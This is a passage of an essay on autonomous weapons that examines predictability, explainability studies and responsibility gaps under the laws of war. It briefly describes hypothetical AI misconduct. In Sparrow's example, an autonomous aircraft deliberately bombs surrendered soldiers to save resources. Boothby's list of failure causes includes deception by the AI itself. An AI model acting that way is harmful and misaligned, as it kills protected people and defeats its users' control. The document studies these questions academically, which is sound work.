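The idea of due care helps explain why predictability matters morally. In Michael Walzer's account of just war, which Leveringhaus summarises, attackers may cause civilian deaths only if they neither intend the deaths nor use them as a means to their goal. The harm must also be proportionate, and the attackers must take "due care". It is hard to take care against a harm without some idea of how it might happen. A pilot who knows that a bomb may overshoot can approach from a direction that keeps a nearby village out of its path. If users have no idea how a weapon might go wrong, they can only restrict it very tightly or not launch it.

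### Wood's case against a general ban

Wood thinks that unpredictability cannot justify a ban on autonomous weapons as a class. A bomb cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so the people who use it have to make that distinction. Wood reads the rule of distinction as mainly regulating how people use weapons, and would judge an autonomous weapon by whether it is "predictable enough for a particular mission". A less predictable weapon will have fewer permissible uses.

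Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work inside, and a few dozen people work in the office building next door. The centre is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside and pose a small risk to the people next door, or send in an armed autonomous drone.

The drone recognises uniforms very well and weapons less well. It sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians as well as all the soldiers. Wood argues that the attacker may use the drone and normally must, because the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm.

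Wood argues that the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The person who launches it carries out the attack, and directs it at the command centre. This is a reply to critics who might object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out as targets. If launching a weapon that sometimes fails to distinguish civilians from soldiers were a breach, dropping a bomb that never distinguishes them would be one too.

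### What the ICRC can reply

Wood's example supports much of the ICRC's view. The attacker knows what kinds of mistake the drone makes and roughly how many people will die as a result, and this knowledge makes the drone the better choice. A second drone might kill no civilians in nine missions out of ten, but enter the office building in the tenth and kill 40. It would also kill four civilians per mission on average, but every launch would carry a 10% chance of killing twice as many as would be proportionate. Wood and the ICRC could both object to the second drone because its effects are less predictable.

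Wood and the ICRC also agree that the law already bans some weapons altogether. Wood acknowledges that combatants may not use weapons that cannot be directed at a military objective. The two sides therefore disagree about whether any real autonomous weapon is so unpredictable that it belongs in this category. Wood's argument is most effective against critics who object to all autonomous weapons. The ICRC is not one of them, since it would permit a ship's defensive gun, for example, under suitable restrictions.

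Wood and the ICRC clearly disagree about the drone in the command centre, because the ICRC would ban all autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC can point out that some of the soldiers inside may be wounded or trying to surrender. This is a difficulty for Wood, who accepts in a note that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful, and that autonomous weapons will arguably need at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless the weapons are used in a way that protects such people. Wood believes that machines can recognise standard signs of surrender, such as raised hands, but does not give the drone in the example this ability.

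A bomb gives nobody a chance to surrender either. But Wood argues that infantry clearing a trench must take more care over wounded enemies than a pilot overhead, because the infantry can see more. A drone that moves through a building with a camera seems more like the infantry than the pilot.

Wood also relies on the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, commanders should be judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. This might seem to excuse a user who could not have known what an autonomous weapon would hit, but the ICRC can answer that the user chose a weapon that made this information unavailable. On its reading, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely controlled missile could do the same job and let its operator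 look at the target before impact, the law may require the commander to choose it. This reply is strong when such an alternative exists, but a crew under attack by fast missiles may not have one.

Finally, states can ban a weapon even though it has some lawful uses. They first tried restricting landmines, in 1980 and again in 1996, when they required measures such as fencing and monitoring. Most states then banned anti-personnel mines altogether, although an army could have used some of them lawfully in a well-guarded field. The ICRC thinks that bans work best before a weapon is in use, as with blinding lasers. States could still agree to a new treaty of this kind even if, as Wood points out, the principle of distinction governs how weapons are used.

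The case for such a treaty depends on whether militaries will use autonomous weapons only in conditions where users can foresee their effects. They have mostly done so with ships' defensive guns, but not with landmines.

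## The view that users must understand the system

To foresee what a weapon will do in a particular place, a commander has to judge whether it will behave there as it has elsewhere. Some lawyers and philosophers argue that nobody can judge this well without understanding the system. They hold that a good record is not enough, even if it supports a confident forecast, because a commander who relies on either assumes that nothing important has changed.

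Conditions always differ in some way from those in which a weapon was used before, and users who understand how it works can better judge which differences matter. Suppose a weapon has found tanks in a desert for three summers with hardly a mistake, and its crew now wants to use it there in January. The air is colder, the shadows are longer and the enemy has repainted its vehicles. A crew that knows the weapon recognises tanks by the heat of their engines will worry about the cold and ignore the paint. A crew that knows only the weapon's record has no reason to worry about one change more than another. It can either refuse to launch whenever anything is different, which means never launching, or launch without knowing whether the changes matter.

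This is a serious objection to relying on a record alone. The crew of Model C, the imaginary weapon that fails in fog, knew its failure rate accurately but did not know that fog made it fail. However, the objection does not specify what a user must understand.

### What there is to understand

A person might understand a weapon's mechanism, meaning how it turns sensor readings into a decision to fire. They might instead understand the reasons for one output, such as why the weapon mistook a particular tractor for a tank. Or they might know the weapon's capabilities and limits, meaning what it does well, in which conditions, and what makes it fail. A person can know the mechanism without knowing the capabilities and limits, or the reverse. For example, a driver can know that a car pulls to the left on wet roads without knowing anything about suspension.

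The crew in the desert needs to know the weapon's limits, and a warning such as "Do not rely on this weapon in cold weather" would be enough. An engineer could work out this warning from the mechanism, but a tester could also write it after trying the weapon in the cold.

### Opacity and the law of armed conflict

In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) make a detailed legal case against opaque weapons. They expect armed forces to find opaque software hard to avoid, because programmers cannot write all the rules in advance for the crowded, changing places where militaries most want automation. People also make some of the necessary judgements by intuition, without being able to explain how. Developers therefore turn to machine learning, despite its opacity.

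Opacity first causes legal problems during a weapon's development. States party to Additional Protocol I must review whether a new weapon would be unlawful, so reviewers need good grounds for thinking that it can distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Developers who cannot interpret the software may miss a flaw that their tests did not expose. Kwik and Van Engers accept that the law does not require perfect accuracy, but cite the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who argue that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail.

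Before an attack, a commander has to consider how the weapon will respond to the number of people and vehicles around the target, and to enemy attempts to fool it. Yet Kwik and Van Engers ask commanders to know little about the software, because few could audit an algorithm and none could do so with lives at stake. Commanders need "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation". Engineers should interpret the software during design and pass on the weaknesses they find, and reviewers can approve a weapon on condition that nobody uses it in certain circumstances. Kwik and Van Engers give the Patriot crews of 2003 as an example of what happens when users aren't told about a system's weaknesses.

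After an attack, states have to investigate violations, prevent them from happening again and prosecute the gravest. If one weapon hits an ambulance and nobody can find out why, commanders do not know whether to withdraw all the others that run the same software. Opacity also hinders prosecutors, who usually have to prove intent. In *United States v. Coscia*, a trader had used an algorithm to manipulate a market, and the court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do this. If he had asked only for profit, and the program had learned to manipulate the market by itself, proving intent would have been much harder. Kwik and Van Engers worry that opacity could protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

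Kwik and Van Engers conclude that no existing rule expressly bans opaque AI, but that a state arguably cannot use a "fully opaque" weapon and still meet all its obligations. How many weapons this rules out depends on what counts as "fully" opaque. If testers have tried a network in many conditions and recorded where it fails, a commander can know a good deal about how it behaves, even though nobody can interpret its internal numbers. Kwik and Van Engers also cite a suggestion that commanders probably need to understand only how inputs affect behaviour. Many systems called black boxes could meet that standard.

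Their argument therefore supports a different kind of understanding for each job. Developers need some understanding of the mechanism to find hidden flaws, investigators need to know the reasons for one output, and commanders need to know the system's capabilities and limits. Even investigators may not need a readable mechanism if they have the weapon's sensor data, because they can rerun the software with one detail changed and see whether the weapon would still attack. If the weapon destroyed its data when it exploded, reading the software would not reveal what the weapon had sensed.

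### The tracing condition

Philosophers have reached a similar requirement by asking when people have what participants in the diplomatic debate call "meaningful human control" over a machine. One account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for what they do only if the decision came from a process that was their own. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a pedestrian at the moment of the crash, but people still blame the driver for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

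The tracing condition extends this idea to machines that many people build and use. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly blame them for those effects.

The same person must both understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know the limits well but assume that only the commanders are responsible for how the weapon is used. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overestimate what the weapon can do because their training was too short. There is then a responsibility gap because nobody meets both requirements, even though the necessary understanding exists within the organisation. Better documentation would not close the gap if the commanders never read it.

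Under this view, users must understand a weapon's capabilities and effects, but not its internal mechanism. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, has listed what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general with competent advisers could settle all of this without knowing how a network recognises a truck. This is still a lot to ask of someone who is also running a battle, and an official procedure that requires generals to consider these points does not ensure that they understand the answers.

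However, this condition can be met even when the user doesn't understand the system. An engineer who understood a weapon perfectly and accepted blame for it would satisfy the condition, even if the officer who launched it knew nothing about it. The account partly addresses this problem by giving users a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. For example, a pilot should learn how the collision-avoidance system works before taking off. But pilots also have to trust mechanics and inspectors, so the duty cannot require them to check everything themselves.

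### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, June 2026), William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. He raises ten linked questions and leaves several open. The hardest is whether good test results are enough when a system may be "reaching those right answers for wrong reasons" and may later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

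In a well-known example, a network learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without fail. It was actually detecting snow, which was in most of its training pictures of wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A weapon with this kind of fault would not be discriminating, however good its results so far, because it responds to the wrong feature. A network that responds to the right features does discriminate, even if no one can explain how. It is difficult to tell which kind of network one has. Engineers can try to examine its inner workings, or they can test it with a picture of a husky in the snow. The test is usually easier, but someone must first think to check whether snow affects the result.

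Boothby's wording hides the difference between explaining an outcome and predicting it. He first asks about a process whose outcome "cannot be explained", but when he turns to proportionality he asks about one whose outcome "cannot be predicted". The second question is much easier to answer, because an attacker cannot weigh civilian harm without foreseeing it. This does not show that an attacker is barred from using a process whose outcome can be predicted but not explained.

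Boothby treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree and expects states to demand more of it where mistakes would be worse. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten. He also thinks commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues to them are lawful, within any limits the state has set. Testers and reviewers would then need to do most of the work of understanding the system. According to Boothby, testers need a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, including hacking, corrupted software and deception by the AI itself, and must test for every one. If Doshi-Velez and Kim are right, this is probably impossible. A list of causes may be shorter than a list of scenarios, but Boothby's list is still open-ended because its last item is "any other cause".

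His best argument for explanations is that people can learn from human mistakes. He grants that humans also err, but says others can usually find out what went wrong, whereas with AI they may not find out in time or at all. This difference is real, but humans are not easier to investigate in every respect. A soldier's account of a mistake may be wrong or self-serving, and investigators cannot rerun the soldier's decision with one detail changed, as they might with an AI system.

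### Seeing the mechanism and missing the mistake

If understanding the mechanism helps users, people who can see how a model works should be better at noticing its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, but both versions made the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment.

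In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version as a black box, even though copying the model would have made participants more accurate on average.

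The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's errors. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. The model priced both far too high because it did not account for how unusual it is to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. Seeing the formula instead of a black box made people correct the model less on the three-bathroom apartment, even though the figures in the formula showed the cause of the error.

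| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the three-bathroom error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Cut prices to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing them the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Did not ask people to guess the model's prediction | Yes |
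| 4, with warning | 403 | Also told people that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the strange apartment. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since the difference disappeared once people saw a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message also improved people's estimates overall, so in effect a sentence about the model's limits helped users more than seeing its full formula.

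Those users were members of the public, paid between $1 and $2.50 to price apartments, so the results cannot show how a trained crew would perform. But the formula did help the researchers, who saw from reading it that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the traps. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

### Can explanations help people foresee what a model will do?

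Most modern AI systems are too large for anyone to print their formulas, so researchers study explanations of individual outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test whether these explanations help. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and they predict what the model will do when the input changes. The counterfactual test is closer to a weapon user's problem, because users have to apply what they learned from past uses to a new one.

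Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, used forward simulation. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a certain stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured overlay was meant to mark this stretch. For some participants it covered exactly the right stretch, and for others it was shifted sideways and covered only part of it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers in 20 more rounds without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

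| Share of the overlay in the right place | Average accuracy | People who could name the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even the perfect overlay helped only some people. In that group, 23 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. People who understood the rule well enough to name it nearly always predicted well, with 12 of 14 reaching 80%. But the other 11 people who reached 80% did not name the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern, though some may have struggled to put what they had learned into words.

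Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. Among those given the worst overlay, 37% agreed that they did, although that group performed barely better than chance. An army that asked its operators whether they understood a weapon could get equally unreliable answers.

The experiment cannot show whether explanations are better than none, because every participant received some kind of explanation. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so participants learned to predict its outputs but had no chance to learn to predict its errors.

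In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared predictions made with and without explanations. Their 28 volunteers saw how GPT-4, now an old language model, had answered a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to an altered version. When they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

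The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the altured question. But they could also mislead. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but insufficient to determine what the model will do next. With so few volunteers, the small gain in accuracy is uncertain. Confidence rose much more, which would be more worrying for a weapon because a confident supervisor has less reason to check again.

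Other AI models did better than the volunteers in the same test. The explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. They also made these models less likely to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer had been wrong. The explanations therefore contained some useful information about GPT-4's behaviour, most of which the human readers did not use.

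There is some evidence that explanations can expose mistakes directly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice in tutoring, cites earlier research in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was wrong. But when the AI was right and its explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting it. Overall, the evidence only weakly supports the idea that explaining outputs lets users foresee errors. None of these experiments tested whether people who understand a system can tell when its past record will stop applying, which is the claim the view most depends on. The experiment with the three-bathroom apartment came closest, and the people who saw the mechanism usually did worse in it.

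### Wood on explanations and handlers

These results are consistent with Wood's (2024) argument in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design a system or repair it after it goes wrong. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and their users only need to know when they work and when they do not. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. Reading them beforehand would not help either, because a list covering every angle, temperature and lighting condition in which the weapon might meet a target would be far too long, and a shorter one would leave out cases that matter.

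Wood thinks that giving a supervisor explanations during an attack might do harm. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a program marks the parts of a photograph that support a label. The marks for "Siberian husky" on a picture of a dog look much like the marks for "transverse flute" on the same picture. A supervisor who saw only the husky version would probably be reassured. Armies might also conclude that anyone with general training can operate any system that provides explanations, and treat explainability as a "check box" for permissible use. The volunteers who became much more confident but hardly more accurate suggest that he is right to worry.

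Wood would rather give each system a dedicated handler, as combat dogs have. A handler can predict what a dog will do better than an animal psychologist who has never met it, even though the handler cannot look into the dog's mind. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. He applies this reasoning to the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 people. In his view, the causes were overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface, and poor communication between units. He thinks an explainable system would not have removed them.

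The best reply is that a handler's familiarity is a form of understanding. Wood dismisses explanations during battle, but not knowledge of a system's limits. Kwik and Van Engers agree with him about limits, and they also leave most of the interpreting to engineers.

Familiarity with a machine is less likely to carry over to new conditions than familiarity with a dog. A handler who has never taken a dog near a helicopter can guess that the noise may frighten it, because loud noises frighten people too. Nobody can predict an image-recognition network's mistakes from human reactions. Its handler's familiarity is closer to another record, unusually detailed but held in one person's memory. A software update can also suddenly change how the machine behaves without changing how it looks. The handler then depends on someone who understands the update well enough to say which behaviour remains the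 same.

### Can a good record replace understanding?

A test record can replace a user's understanding of the mechanism if it separates results by condition and shows where testing stopped. A user with such a record knows the weapon's capabilities and limits. A single overall failure rate, however low, is not an adequate substitute, because it gives a crew in the desert no reason to consider how cold might affect the weapon.

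However, testers can rarely compile such a record without some understanding of their own. Suppose ten conditions, such as fog, snow and dusk, might affect a weapon, and each is either present or absent. They can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. To rule out a failure rate above 1% in every combination, testers would need about 300 failure-free trials in each, or about 307,000 in total. If engineers can establish from how the weapon works that only two conditions matter, four combinations remain, and about 1,200 trials are enough. The engineers may be mistaken, so testers should still try a sample of the other combinations. The engineers may also have overlooked an eleventh condition, as the developers of a wolf detector might overlook snow.

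Somebody therefore has to understand more about the system than its record, but it need not be the person who launches the weapon. The person who launches it must still be the one to notice when a known limit applies that day. For example, a warning about fog is useful only if the crew can find out whether there is fog over the target.

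## Must a responsible user foresee the particular attack?

A crew that knows its weapon's limits and has checked that none applies that day still does not know which radar the weapon will attack. All the views described so far permit the crew to launch under some conditions, so they assume that a person can be responsible for a strike without foreseeing that particular strike. Some philosophers reject this assumption and conclude that autonomous weapons can kill people without anyone being responsible.

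### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals specify what they will do and so give the operator control over them. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not behave as the manual describes. Matthias then imagines a lift system that keeps learning from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

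*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine, and rejects all three.

1. In a just war, people must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths.
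2. **The foresight premise:** people can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person could foresee and control it.
3. Nobody who builds or deploys a highly autonomous weapon can foresee or control which targets it will choose.
4. Nobody can hold the weapon itself responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore, people cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for the deaths that result from its choices.
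6. Therefore, it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Matthias does not take the last step, and thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. An army could still punish the commanding officer, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair.

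### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The foresight premise can mean that a person must foresee the particular harm, or only the kind of harm and roughly how likely it is.

The strict reading is hard to believe. Someone who drops bricks from a roof into a busy street without looking cannot foresee whom they will hit, but people would still blame them if someone died. The looser reading is more plausible, but it makes step 3 false for many weapons, because users of a well-tested weapon may know what kinds of mistake it makes and how often. For these weapons, neither reading makes both steps true.

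Sparrow concedes that if autonomy meant only that users could not always predict a weapon, using one would be like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who accepted the risk of a stray shell would be responsible for any deaths it caused. But Sparrow thinks autonomy must mean something more, because armies expect autonomous weapons to hit the right targets more reliably than "dumb" ones. He argues that the officer is not responsible because the machine really chooses, and he compares it to a child soldier. A child assassin might be more likely than a bomb to kill the right person, but the commander does not control the child's choices, and the child is too young to bear the blame.

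Sparrow narrows his argument considerably by admitting that the sense in which a machine "could" choose another target remains mysterious, and by accepting that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. Software that compares a radar signal with a stored signature does not choose as a child does, even when its errors are hard to predict.

Matthias has a different objection. Even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, that does not guarantee a lift without errors, so Matthias thinks the figure does not answer the question of responsibility. A failure rate does not identify anyone at fault for a particular failure, but a person does not need a guarantee to be responsible for taking a risk. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in fifty is responsible for deciding to operate. If the operation was the patient's best chance and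 the patient dies, the surgeon has to explain the decision but has done nothing wrong. Nobody is to blame for the death, but there is no responsibility gap, because the surgeon made the decision and can justify it.

Even on the looser reading, the user's foresight can't be too vague. Everyone who launches a complex weapon can foresee that "something may go wrong", but this doesn't help them prevent it. A user who knows that the weapon sometimes mistakes ambulances for army trucks can keep it away from hospitals. A sensible minimum is therefore enough detail for the user to take precautions or decide against the launch. If the user knows who is nearby, a bare failure rate is enough to decide whether to launch, but it helps little with precautions.

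### Connecting a person's intent to the result

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) describes predictability and reliability as ways to connect a person's intent with the eventual consequences of using a machine. This connection is looser for an autonomous weapon because its user intends to destroy whatever matches a signature rather than a specific target.

The ICRC concludes that this weakens moral responsibility. Investigators may be able to explain that the victims matched the signature, but perhaps nobody could justify attacking them in those particular circumstances. Better performance would not answer this objection. The ICRC says a weapon could attack combatants very predictably and reliably and still raise concerns about human agency and dignity.

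The strength of this objection depends on the target. A ship's crew has the same good reason to shoot down every missile flying towards it, so it does not need a separate intention for each one. But one soldier may be fighting while the next is trying to surrender, and a general intention to attack soldiers cannot take account of such differences.

The ICRC also points out that it may be impossible to say how likely a given action is if a system is inherently unpredictable. The looser reading requires users to know roughly how likely the harm is, so even on that reading the foresight premise may rule out some weapons, such as those that keep learning in use.

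### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard hold that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable, but they have proposed a way for someone to be responsible for outcomes that nobody could foresee. In what they call a "moral gambit", a person who designs, develops or uses the weapon accepts responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including any blame, while hoping that nothing bad happens.

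Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, had proposed that someone of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a robot's actions. Taddeo and Blanchard think that responsibility based on rank is merely nominal and could create scapegoats. They insist that people accept the gambit voluntarily and as individuals, not under orders or as part of a job. The person must also know the risks, so the army has to provide decision-makers with a high level of technical understanding, interpretable systems, and records of how developers built the weapon. The gambit therefore requires a good deal of understandability, though it does not require users to predict every outcome.

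Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, and only if the army has reduced the risk of accidental deaths as far as possible. With a lethal weapon, they argue, the person would be gambling with other people's lives. An unpredictable weapon would violate civilians' immunity. Even if soldiers give up their right not to be killed, they do so on the understanding that their enemies will kill them only intentionally and within certain rules.

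Whether a weapon counts as lethal depends on its purpose. A loitering weapon that destroys radars is therefore non-lethal if its purpose is to destroy equipment. But radars often have people inside or beside them, so the condition about accidental deaths might rule out most such attacks. The gambit would then be available mainly where few people could be hurt, which is where it is least needed.

There is also some doubt about what acceptance achieves. A promise to pay for any damage may help the victims. But if nobody could have foreseen the harm, the promise does not make the person who gave it more careless or cruel, so it is unclear why they deserve more blame. If they do, it is probably because they knowingly exposed others to a risk, and they would deserve that blame even if they had accepted nothing. The gambit is useful in practice mainly because it identifies a particular person before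 the launch and gives them a strong reason to ask questions.

### Criminal intent and a 2% chance

The International Criminal Court requires much more foresight than most moral accounts do. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a conviction requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The second form covers someone who blows up an airliner to claim the insurance on its cargo, knowing that the passengers will die but perhaps not wanting them to.

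Greipl's *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (2023) traces how the court's judges decided how certain the accused must be under the second form. In 2007, a pre-trial chamber in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga thought it was enough for the accused to see a risk and accept it, a state of mind called *dolus eventualis* that is close to recklessness. In 2009, another chamber, in the case against the politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, rejected this reading and required "virtual certainty". This became the court's leading view, and the court reaffirmed it in the later Katanga case, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

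A commander who launches a weapon like Model B near a village, knowing that it has a 2% chance of attacking the wrong kind of target, is far from virtually certain that it will do so. One commander may hope that it will not, while another, using the same weapon with the same error rate, may want villagers to die and hope that it will fail. On most scholars' reading, the second commander can have criminal intent even if both launches kill the same number of people, because a person who means to cause a harm does not have to think it likely. Some scholars, however, require even this commander to be aware that the harm will occur.

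But someone who approves 300 launches can be virtually certain that the weapon will fail at least once, because the probability is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. It would be strange to convict them on that basis alone, since some stray shells are virtually certain in any long artillery campaign. The failure rate does not make civilian deaths virtually certain in any one attack.

Greipl explains that even this strict standard requires the accused to foresee only the essential course of events. For example, a soldier who uses a learning weapon to kill a wounded enemy does not have to know exactly how the weapon will do it. The case is harder if the weapon kills a different wounded soldier instead. National legal systems have doctrines for such cases, including "transferred intent", but a machine's part in the mistake may make it harder to show that the accused caused the death.

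### Recklessness

Some courts may accept recklessness as enough for a war crime. They would then have to decide whether the user consciously took an unjustified risk. Whether a 2% error rate is too high would depend on the target, the place and the alternatives. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, finds no agreement on how many errors are acceptable, and asks whether even a 50% or 70% error rate would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. Comparing the weapon with human soldiers is little help, because there are few statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong target.

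A lower standard would also help prosecutors less than it might seem. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of Bo's earlier work, reports that even *dolus eventualis* might be too hard to establish in most cases where humans and machines work together. Autonomy changes what the people involved know and notice. An operator who trusts the machine may never think about the risk that it is wrong, in which case they have not consciously accepted that risk.

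The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that none of this is new. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or a soldier honestly mistakes a car for a tank, nobody has committed a crime. He adds that autonomous weapons might cause fewer such deaths. Bo agrees that a gap in criminal responsibility already exists but denies that it is inevitable. A strike described as a "mistake" may have resulted from a series of avoidable failures by planners, analysts and commanders. Bo expects courts to pay more attention to whether the risks were foreseeable and understandable, and to people who failed to supervise a weapon properly.

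Heller's argument works against the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely bad, but it does not show that armies should tolerate deaths they could have prevented. It also compares only the number of deaths for which no one is guilty. An army can sometimes learn from those deaths even if it cannot punish anyone for them.

### Why a state may be responsible when its soldiers are not

Bo and colleagues explain that a state can be responsible even if no soldier is guilty. A known error rate matters more for the state than for the crew. If 2% of launches fail, a crew that launches one weapon has a 98% chance of seeing no failure, while a state that plans 300 launches should expect about six. The state can choose a different weapon, improve this one or restrict where its forces use it. If it could easily do these things but does none of them, there is a good case that it failed to take feasible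 precautions. The case is weaker if the state used the best weapon available and kept it away from civilians.

### One loitering weapon and four fatal strikes

Suppose a crew sends a loitering weapon over a stretch of coast for two hours, hoping to destroy an enemy air defence radar. This scenario has four versions, and civilians die in each.

- **Faulty fuse.** The weapon dives at the right radar, but its fuse works too late, and it skids into a house before exploding. The crew knew from tests that this happens in 2% of launches.
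- **Snow.** The army's testers discovered that the weapon mistakes civilian weather radars for military ones in snow, but nobody told the crew. It snows, and the weapon destroys a weather station.
- **Hospital.** The weapon works correctly and hits the right radar, but the enemy has moved the radar beside a hospital since the launch.
- **Unexplained error.** In conditions like those of the tests, the weapon attacks a ferry's radar. Engineers can reproduce the error but cannot explain it.

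The table shows whom each view would hold morally responsible. "The commander" means the person who decided to launch.

| View | Faulty fuse | Snow | Hospital | Unexplained error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven reliability is enough | The commander, if 2% was too high for that place; otherwise nobody is at fault | Those who withheld the test results | The commander, if the area was unsuitable | Nobody, if the tests were adequate |
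| The effects must be predictable | The commander, if the risk to the house was foreseeable and unjustified | Those who withheld the test results | The commander, if such a move was foreseeable | The commander, if the launch relied on a forecast that the tests did not support |
| Users must understand the system | The commander, who knew the risk, if it was unjustified | Those who withheld the test results, and the commander if they failed to ask about limits | The commander, if they ignored the fact that the weapon cannot recognise a hospital | Those who approved the weapon, if they did not understand its limits |
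| Responsibility gap | The commander, as with artillery | Those who withheld the test results | The commander, as with artillery | Nobody, if the error was beyond anyone's foresight and control |
| Moral gambit, if allowed | Whoever accepted it | Those who withheld the test results, because the crew could not give informed acceptance | Whoever accepted it | Whoever accepted it |

The views differ least about the snow, a limitation the army knew about. Matthias notes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine whose manual does not properly state its dangers. Sparrow adds that once a manufacturer has disclosed a limitation, responsibility passes to those who send the weapon into battle. Because the army knew, the crew's ignorance does not create a responsibility gap. The state would also struggle to defend itself, because the testers who knew about the snow and the crew who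 launched the weapon both acted on its behalf.

The fuse is the clearest example of responsibility based on a known failure rate. The commander could not foresee that this launch would fail, but could foresee what would happen if it did, and could see the houses behind the radar. If the weapon could have approached from the sea and would then have skidded into an empty field, the commander is to blame for not choosing that route. If there was no safer way to destroy the radar, which was guiding attacks on a city, the deaths may be a tragedy for which nobody is to blame.

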